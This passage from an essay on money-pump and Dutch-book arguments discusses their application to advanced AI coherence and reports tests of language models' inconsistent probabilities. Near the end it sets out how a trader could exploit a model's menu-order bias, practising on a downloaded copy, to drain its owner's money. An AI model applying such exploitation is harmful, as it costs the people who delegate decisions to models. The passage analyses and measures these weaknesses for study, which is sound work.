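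This explains why the same move doesn't work against the juror who fears the lawyer's speech. She doesn't think the credence the speech might give her would be reasonable, so she has only one price for a ticket on guilt. But the move also doesn't apply to a racegoer who endorses conditionalization in the evening and fails to follow it in the morning. Christensen avoids the second visit by criticising what someone endorses at one time instead of how her beliefs change.

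### One choice among three contracts

In a parallel argument against cyclic preferences, the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and lets the candidate take one. He offers no trades and charges no fee. Whichever contract she takes, she prefers one of the others. Gustafsson defended this argument in a 2013 paper, *The Irrelevance of the Diachronic Money-Pump Argument for Acyclicity*. As Levy describes it, the paper treats the exploiter as a dramatic device. On this view, the fault is that cyclic preferences can't lead to a choice that satisfies the agent, and neither foresight nor planning will fix that.

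One reply to Isaac Levi's argument from the same choice is that some cycles are benign, because ranking options two at a time may leave open what to choose from three. Gustafsson tries to avoid this reply by stipulating that the candidate must take one of the contracts. His argument then doesn't depend on which one she would take, because there will be another she prefers to it.

Levy answers that we can't learn what she prefers when all three are available by forcing her to choose. To infer this from her pairwise preferences, we need an assumption such as the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this axiom, if she chooses one option over another, she may never choose the second when the first is also available. Since she would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, taking any of the three would violate the axiom. Without it, she could pick one at random, or judge the three in some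 other way.

Levy illustrates this with Broome's traveller, who can happily choose Rome from the full set because going there would make him look cultured rather than cowardly. But the traveller's preferences may not be truly cyclic, so Levy also considers someone who regards C as the same outcome whether she chooses it over A or over B. He says that even she may regard C differently when both A and B are available. This is harder to accept, because if it makes no difference which alternative she turns down in a choice between two, she needs some reason why turning down both should matter.

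But she may not need to see C differently. Gustafsson's 2022 book describes a rule under which an agent may choose an option unless she prefers some rival both to that option and to everything she prefers that option to. This rule lets the candidate choose A, B or C, but not A-minus when A is available. In that book, Gustafsson mentions the single-choice argument only in a footnote, as an alternative to the pumps he relies on.

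The single choice removes all four conditions of linkage, since there is only one offer and nothing to carry over, but it needs an assumption that connects her choices between two options to her choice among three. The upfront pump doesn't need that assumption because she compares only two final outcomes at each offer. Levy thinks the pumps also fail, because agents can avoid them by looking ahead or planning. But he wrote before the upfront pump, which works on agents who look ahead.

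Mongin objects to an earlier step, which the single-choice argument would need against someone like the coffee drinker. Her preferences among one, two and three lumps of sugar aren't cyclic, and if she could choose any of the cups, she could take the one with three lumps and prefer neither of the others to it. Gustafsson's 2010 argument uses tickets that pay different cups depending on the colour of a ball to construct a cycle in her preferences. Mongin points out that she might assign one colour zero probability, which would remove one of the three strict preferences in the cycle.

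His deeper objection is that an agent's preferences among the outcomes may change with the event. He imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit he will be in a year. If he is very fit, he will find three Alpine peaks equally dull, and if he is unfit, he will find them equally horrendous. He will prefer the highest to the lowest only if he is moderately fit, and even then he will be indifferent between either of them and the middle one. Tickets that depend on his fitness give him only one strict preference, but a cycle needs three. Coloured balls don't solve the problem, because each colour still leaves his fitness uncertain.

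The tickets therefore work only if the agent's preferences vary enough, or stay constant enough, across events to produce the three strict preferences. The argument still depends on how her preferences in different situations are related, even though nobody has to trade with her between events.

### Predicting that agents will become coherent

People also use money pumps and Dutch books to predict that agents will tend to become coherent, because incoherence loses them money or something else they want. If the dean charges the candidate often enough, she may change her preferences, but her twin has lost nothing and has nothing to learn from. The no-luck principle implies the same verdict on both sisters wherever they work, but a prediction about them has to take their workplaces into account.

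Gustafsson doesn't make this prediction, but he responds to two doubts Etchart raises about whether exploitation would happen. Etchart first suggests that most people are inconsistent over time, so they wouldn't do to others what they wouldn't like others to do to them. Gustafsson replies that inconsistent people could still be exploited by consistent people, or by anyone who doesn't live by the golden rule. Etchart also suggests that competition among exploiters would bring down the price. Gustafsson replies that the victims would still lose their money.

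The first reply shows that exploiters could exist, but a prediction of actual losses requires that enough of them do. The second reply doesn't justify that prediction either, because competition can remove the victim's loss as well as the exploiter's profit. Competition removes the loss for some of the inconsistent consumers in the markets Laibson and Yariv model, although their theorem doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

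Even when linked offers occur, the losses may be too small to make anyone change their preferences. In one earlier example, the candidate lost less than $2 on average. If the effort of changing her preferences would be worse for her than losing that amount, she would do better to keep them. If the eccentric benefactor were paying her $1,000 a year for her cycle, she would have a strong reason to keep it.

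She might also respond to her losses by refusing to do business with deans who ask for $20. She would then be safe from them and still have cyclic preferences. So linked offers will push her towards coherence only if they reach her often, she loses more from them than she would by changing her preferences, and she has no easier way to avoid them.

If she expects to meet exploiters, she might change her preferences before she loses anything. But how much she would give up to be safe from them should depend on how likely she thinks they are. She might also find Gustafsson's book convincing, and a merely possible dean is enough for that. She would then become coherent because she wants to be rational, not to avoid losses.

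## Exploitation arguments applied to AI systems

Some people who try to predict how advanced AI will behave argue that losses will push a capable system towards coherence. They argue that it won't keep paying for things it could have had for free, so it will come to act as if it maximised expected utility. If they are right, we can know something about such a system before anyone builds it.

### Taxi rides and hospital budgets

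*There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, 2023) traces the idea to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 paper, Omohundro wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. He was thinking of self-improving systems, and in a talk on that paper, *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he argued that they will want to clarify their goals. For example, a chess program asked to play checkers as well has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function can record the weights.

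Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the website Arbital. He borrows Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The drivers charge the normal fare and nobody is trying to exploit the passenger, but each ride starts where the last one ended, and the same person pays for them all.

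In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and cares only about saving lives. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. Yudkowsky argues that unless Robert's choices fit a single price per life, Robert could save more lives by spending the same money differently. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions when an option is too big for the budget.

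Here the shared budget links the choices. If the transplant and the machines belonged to two hospitals that couldn't share money, the administrators could pay very different prices per life and each still save as many people as their own funds allowed.

Yudkowsky claims that a powerful AI system will look coherent to people if they can't see it harming its own interests, even if its choices are circular in some way too subtle for them to notice. He doesn't predict that advanced AI will be perfectly coherent, since perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

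He also says that his demonstrations are not proofs, and at least one of them fails against an agent with foresight. That demonstration uses a coin toss that pays nothing on heads. On tails, the prize depends on a switch: setting A pays $1 million for certain, and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. An agent with Allais preferences pays a penny before the toss to move the switch from A to B, then pays another penny to move it back if the coin lands tails. If the agent foresees the second payment, it has no reason to make the first. Gustafsson's pump for Allais preferences avoids this problem by charging the agent to stop the later offers.

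### Three premises about advanced AI

Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least roughly as capable as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He finds three premises in it:

- An exploiter can inflict a certain loss on any agent that violates one of the four axioms of expected utility theory.
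- AGI won't be exploitable in this way.
- Knowing that AGI acts as if it maximised expected utility would help us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The premise about the axioms fails for continuity, because paying a penny to remove a tiny risk is not a certain loss. He also doubts that AGI would avoid such payments, since a system that gave infinite weight to preventing infinite suffering would pay something to reduce any chance of it. A swindler might try to exploit this by promising infinite value for £100, but the system would have to consider whether giving £100 to a probable liar was the best way to pursue it. Bales suggests that defenders could drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

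The argument that AGI won't be exploitable is that developers and AI systems themselves will put enormous effort into making AGI competent, and competition will add pressure to do so. Bales answers that company boards also face strong competitive pressure, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if every member's preferences are transitive. Presumably few people exploit these boards, or voting has benefits that make up for the losses.

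He then compares the advantages and disadvantages of being immune to exploitation. Immunity to a money pump has no benefit if nobody operates the pump. To pump an AGI with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, someone would have to know about those preferences, want to exploit them and have access to the mineral. An adversary could also exploit a perfectly coherent system by deceiving it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market.

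Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. The effort spent on it could have improved the system at something else, such as finance. Full coherence is computationally intractable for a system that represents the world in fine detail. A system that designs its own successor may also do worse by its own preferences if it makes the successor coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor may then pay to exchange C for A, even though the original system prefers C.

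The remaining premise, that the model would help us predict behaviour, fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If an agent pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, we can say it most values a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. As with Broome's traveller, we have to decide which differences between outcomes can matter to the agent before we can call its choices inconsistent.

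Bales keeps a weaker conclusion, that development will push AGI towards something like immunity to exploitation, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This version depends on trades actually being linked, while the original argument relied on merely possible losses.

### Whether any theorem proves it

Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or be liable to choose something worse than an available alternative, though many writers on AI risk have said that "coherence theorems" prove this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey describe agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, and don't concern losses. Dutch-book arguments restrict an agent's credences but not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls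 the real argument for expected utility, does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments are meant to justify axioms such as completeness, but they rest on premises about rationality, and predicting how an AI will behave requires different premises. Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on decision-tree separability, which implies that options an agent has passed up don't affect which of its remaining choices are rational. To predict that advanced AI will have complete preferences, we would need to assume that such options won't in fact affect its choices. Thornley sees no reason to expect this, since a system with preferential gaps can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down.

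Some readers found the post's title misleading because the theorems it lists are real and relate to coherence. Thornley replied that none of those theorems states or implies the claim he is criticising.

Another reply was that an agent that sticks to its past choices will eventually look to an observer as if it had complete preferences. Thornley answered that we can't tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether it is losing anything. An agent that pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla has wasted its money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. To predict whether it will change its behaviour, we have to specify what its preferences are about, and once we do, we may also find that they are incomplete.

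One reader found a flaw in the protective rule. If an agent turns down X for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly, the rule would forbid the agent from accepting a slightly worse version of X, even though that would be better than what it has. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning X down.

Another reader pointed out that the rule takes up memory that the agent might put to better use, and that it helps only if others respect a refusal. A wolf, for example, can eat a sheep without its consent. This danger is real, but it isn't a money pump, because it doesn't depend on the sheep having inconsistent preferences.

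John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, question whether gaps in an agent's preferences would last. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function. If the subagents can make contracts with one another, they will tend to fill the gaps, so the agent will commit to complete preferences or modify itself to have them. Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* partly in reply to Wentworth and Lorell's claim that gaps lead agents to choose dominated strategies. If his theorems are right, subagents don't need contracts to avoid a sure loss, though they may have other reasons to make them.

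### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence arguments don't prove that AI will be coherent, but she thinks they reveal an incentive towards coherence. In her view, a system or its makers may have a reason to reform its preferences, and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes that AI systems face some pressure towards coherence but won't necessarily become coherent.

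Grace responds to Rohin Shah, who pointed out that even a robot twitching on the ground could be maximising some utility function. She answers that the pressure acts on the preferences a system actually has, not on those an observer could attribute to it. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that allows fewer visits than the original $5 one. Someone might want exactly this sequence of purchases, but if the assistant simply cares about gym access and money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

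If a system's preferences themselves refer to the context, they can differ between contexts without being incoherent, and the system has no reason of its own to change them. Grace imagines a system that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. Its owner may still have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better.

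The strength of the pressure depends on where the losses come from. Human exploiters would seem to pose little threat to a system much more capable than people, since they would have to find a flaw in its preferences and arrange a series of offers around it. The usual reply is that nature and competition also impose losses, as the taxi rides do.

Bales accepts that external events can lead an incoherent agent through a bad series of choices. But he thinks this would justify only a limited immunity, which is likely to develop anyway, whereas an adversary could look for any flaw. External events are even less of a threat to an agent that looks ahead. The upfront pump, for example, works only if its offers come in a particular order and stop once the agent pays, and unplanned events will rarely fit that pattern.

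Competition can push AI systems toward consistent preferences even if no one exploits them, because a company whose systems waste money may lose business to one whose systems don't. But markets can also protect inconsistent traders, and company boards still make decisions by voting, which can produce inconsistent choices. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't eliminated Allais preferences in people, though machines may be easier to change.

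### Losses that fall between training episodes

Developers train many AI systems on separate episodes, each of which starts afresh. In each episode, the system works on a task and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high scores more likely. Bales notes that we would expect this kind of training to produce coherence mainly in situations similar to the training environment. The following is an unpublished inference from the four conditions of linkage.

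The trainer has access to the system in every episode, but money and goods usually don't carry over, because each episode starts with a new supply. Parameter changes do persist, so the system can learn from a loss, though only if the loss affected a score.

Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent for a firm with two teams. The agent pays $5 to exchange a box of matte paper for glossy when the design team asks for paper, and $5 to exchange glossy for matte when the accounts team asks. The table shows how each exchange changes the agent's score, compared with refusing, under three scoring methods. In the last column, both requests belong to one episode that starts with matte paper, and the trainer scores only what the agent holds at the end.

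| What the score counts | Design episode | Accounts episode | Both requests in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | −$5 | −$5 | −$10 |
| Money, plus $8 for holding glossy paper | +$3 | −$13 | −$10 |
| Money, plus $8 for holding the paper the current team prefers | +$3 | +$3 | −$10 |

If the score counts only money, training discourages both exchanges. If the score always includes a bonus for glossy paper, training discourages exchanging glossy for matte. Either way, the system becomes more consistent because the score already treats at least one exchange as a mistake, not because anyone has noticed that the trades form a circle.

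In the bottom row, both exchanges raise the score, so training on separate episodes strengthens both habits. If the firm then gives the agent a single storeroom and bank account, the agent will pay $10 each time the two requests recur. An episode combining both exchanges would have revealed the loss.

Training on separate episodes could still make a system more consistent. The same parameters produce its behaviour in every episode, so what it learns from one team's requests may affect how it handles the other's. But the combined loss would not contribute to this effect.

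An agent that keeps a budget and a memory from one task to the next has a reason to avoid losses, because they add up, and it can remember what it has already turned down. It also has more for an exploiter to take. The most exposed system is one that keeps no memory between tasks but spends from an account that persists. Its losses add up, but it can neither remember the last exchange nor foresee the next. Many assistants could be in this position if they start each conversation afresh but buy things for the same owner.

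### Fifteen models and a hypothetical bookie

Language models give inconsistent answers, and bets based on those answers would lose money if someone linked them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models for probabilities about a stock's return the next day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about the 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges. They repeated this for 100 stock-date pairs. In the basic test, each question went to a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

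In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the range that covered both. These answers have the same fault as the football fan's credences about the cup. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a bookie could have guaranteed in each case, as a share of the total stakes. A ticket that pays $1 counts as a stake of $1.

The average guaranteed profit per $1,000 of stakes ranged from $2.07 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to $199.40 for Mistral Small 3.2. Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers stayed the same every time the researchers repeated the questions.

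In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, giving the model a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more consistent, but naming the company and adding a news headline made it less so. Some irrelevant remarks raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came when the person asking reported feeling optimistic or said they had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Mentioning that their phone battery was at 70% also had an effect.

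When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This matters for the condition of matched knowledge, because the bookie can compare answers from as many sessions as he likes, while the model gets only one question per session. Like the quiz player who couldn't think of Oman, the model gives conflicting prices only because it answers the questions separately.

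Andrews and Sarkar use the profit in these tests only as a measure of inconsistency. The model's forecasts weren't offers to trade, and no one lost any money. To collect the profit, a bookie would need someone to honour the prices from every session out of the same account.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes similar tests of AI agents built on language models, which look for three kinds of Dutch book. The first uses different probabilities for two descriptions of the same event, as a framing pump does. The second uses a higher probability for a narrower event than for a broader one that contains it. The third uses probabilities for an event and its complement that don't add up to 1.

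A model that updates its forecasts could also fall for a Dutch book spread over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) works out the largest share of its starting wealth that a bookie could take as a sure loss, if the model can't lose more than it has. The share is

D / (1 + D),

where D measures the distance between the model's current forecast and the average of the forecasts it expects to make after learning more. For a yes-or-no question, D is simply the difference between the two probabilities. If a model now gives an event a probability of 60%, but its expected later forecast is 50%, D is 0.1 and the bookie can take at most 1/11 of its wealth, or about 9%. As with the racegoer, he has to trade both before and after the update.

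### Whether more capable models are more consistent

In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this correlation is to be expected, because Paleka and colleagues had shown that correcting incoherent forecasts can improve them on average, whatever the outcome. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, ahead of the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee more consistent answers to questions asked separately. The ranking might change with a different subject or different prompts.

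Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their average return and risk. The models' choices were transitive, or very nearly so. On this evidence, a money pump that relies on cyclic preferences would have little to exploit.

Moving an investment to a different place in the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding an option that was clearly worse than another could also change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two to the other. Buchanan and Foster found that this instability affected the models' choices only when two options were almost equally attractive.

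A trader who chooses the order in which investments are listed might still profit from a model that favors the first one. Suppose an investment is worth $3 more to the model when it is listed first, and investment A is otherwise worth $1 more to it than investment B. If the model holds A and the trader lists B first, the model will pay up to $2 to switch to B. If the trader then lists A first, the model will pay up to $4 to switch back. The two trades could cost the model's owner up to $6 and leave the owner with the original investment. If A were otherwise worth over $3 more than B, the model would refuse the first trade.

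This calculation assumes that the model would trade in line with its menu choices and wouldn't look ahead to later trades. In the experiment, the models only picked from menus. They paid no fees and carried nothing over from one choice to the next. Buchanan and Foster point out that in a real money pump, the person who had delegated the decision would bear the loss.

If anyone can download a model, the trader could also practise on his own copy, trying different menus until he finds a sequence that works. He would then know how the model will respond to offers it hasn't yet seen, which again makes the condition of matched knowledge harder to meet. Bales mentions access to a system's source code as one reason exploiting AI might be easier than exploiting people.

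Training could use the same search. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against an adversary that looks for Dutch books in their answers. Andrews and Sarkar suggest a related method, scoring a whole set of answers by the profit a bookie could guarantee from them. Either method would combine answers to separate questions into a single score, so the trainer would supply the carry-over that separate episodes lack. The purchasing agent's two habits would then count against it, if the adversary compared the design team's requests with the accounts team's.
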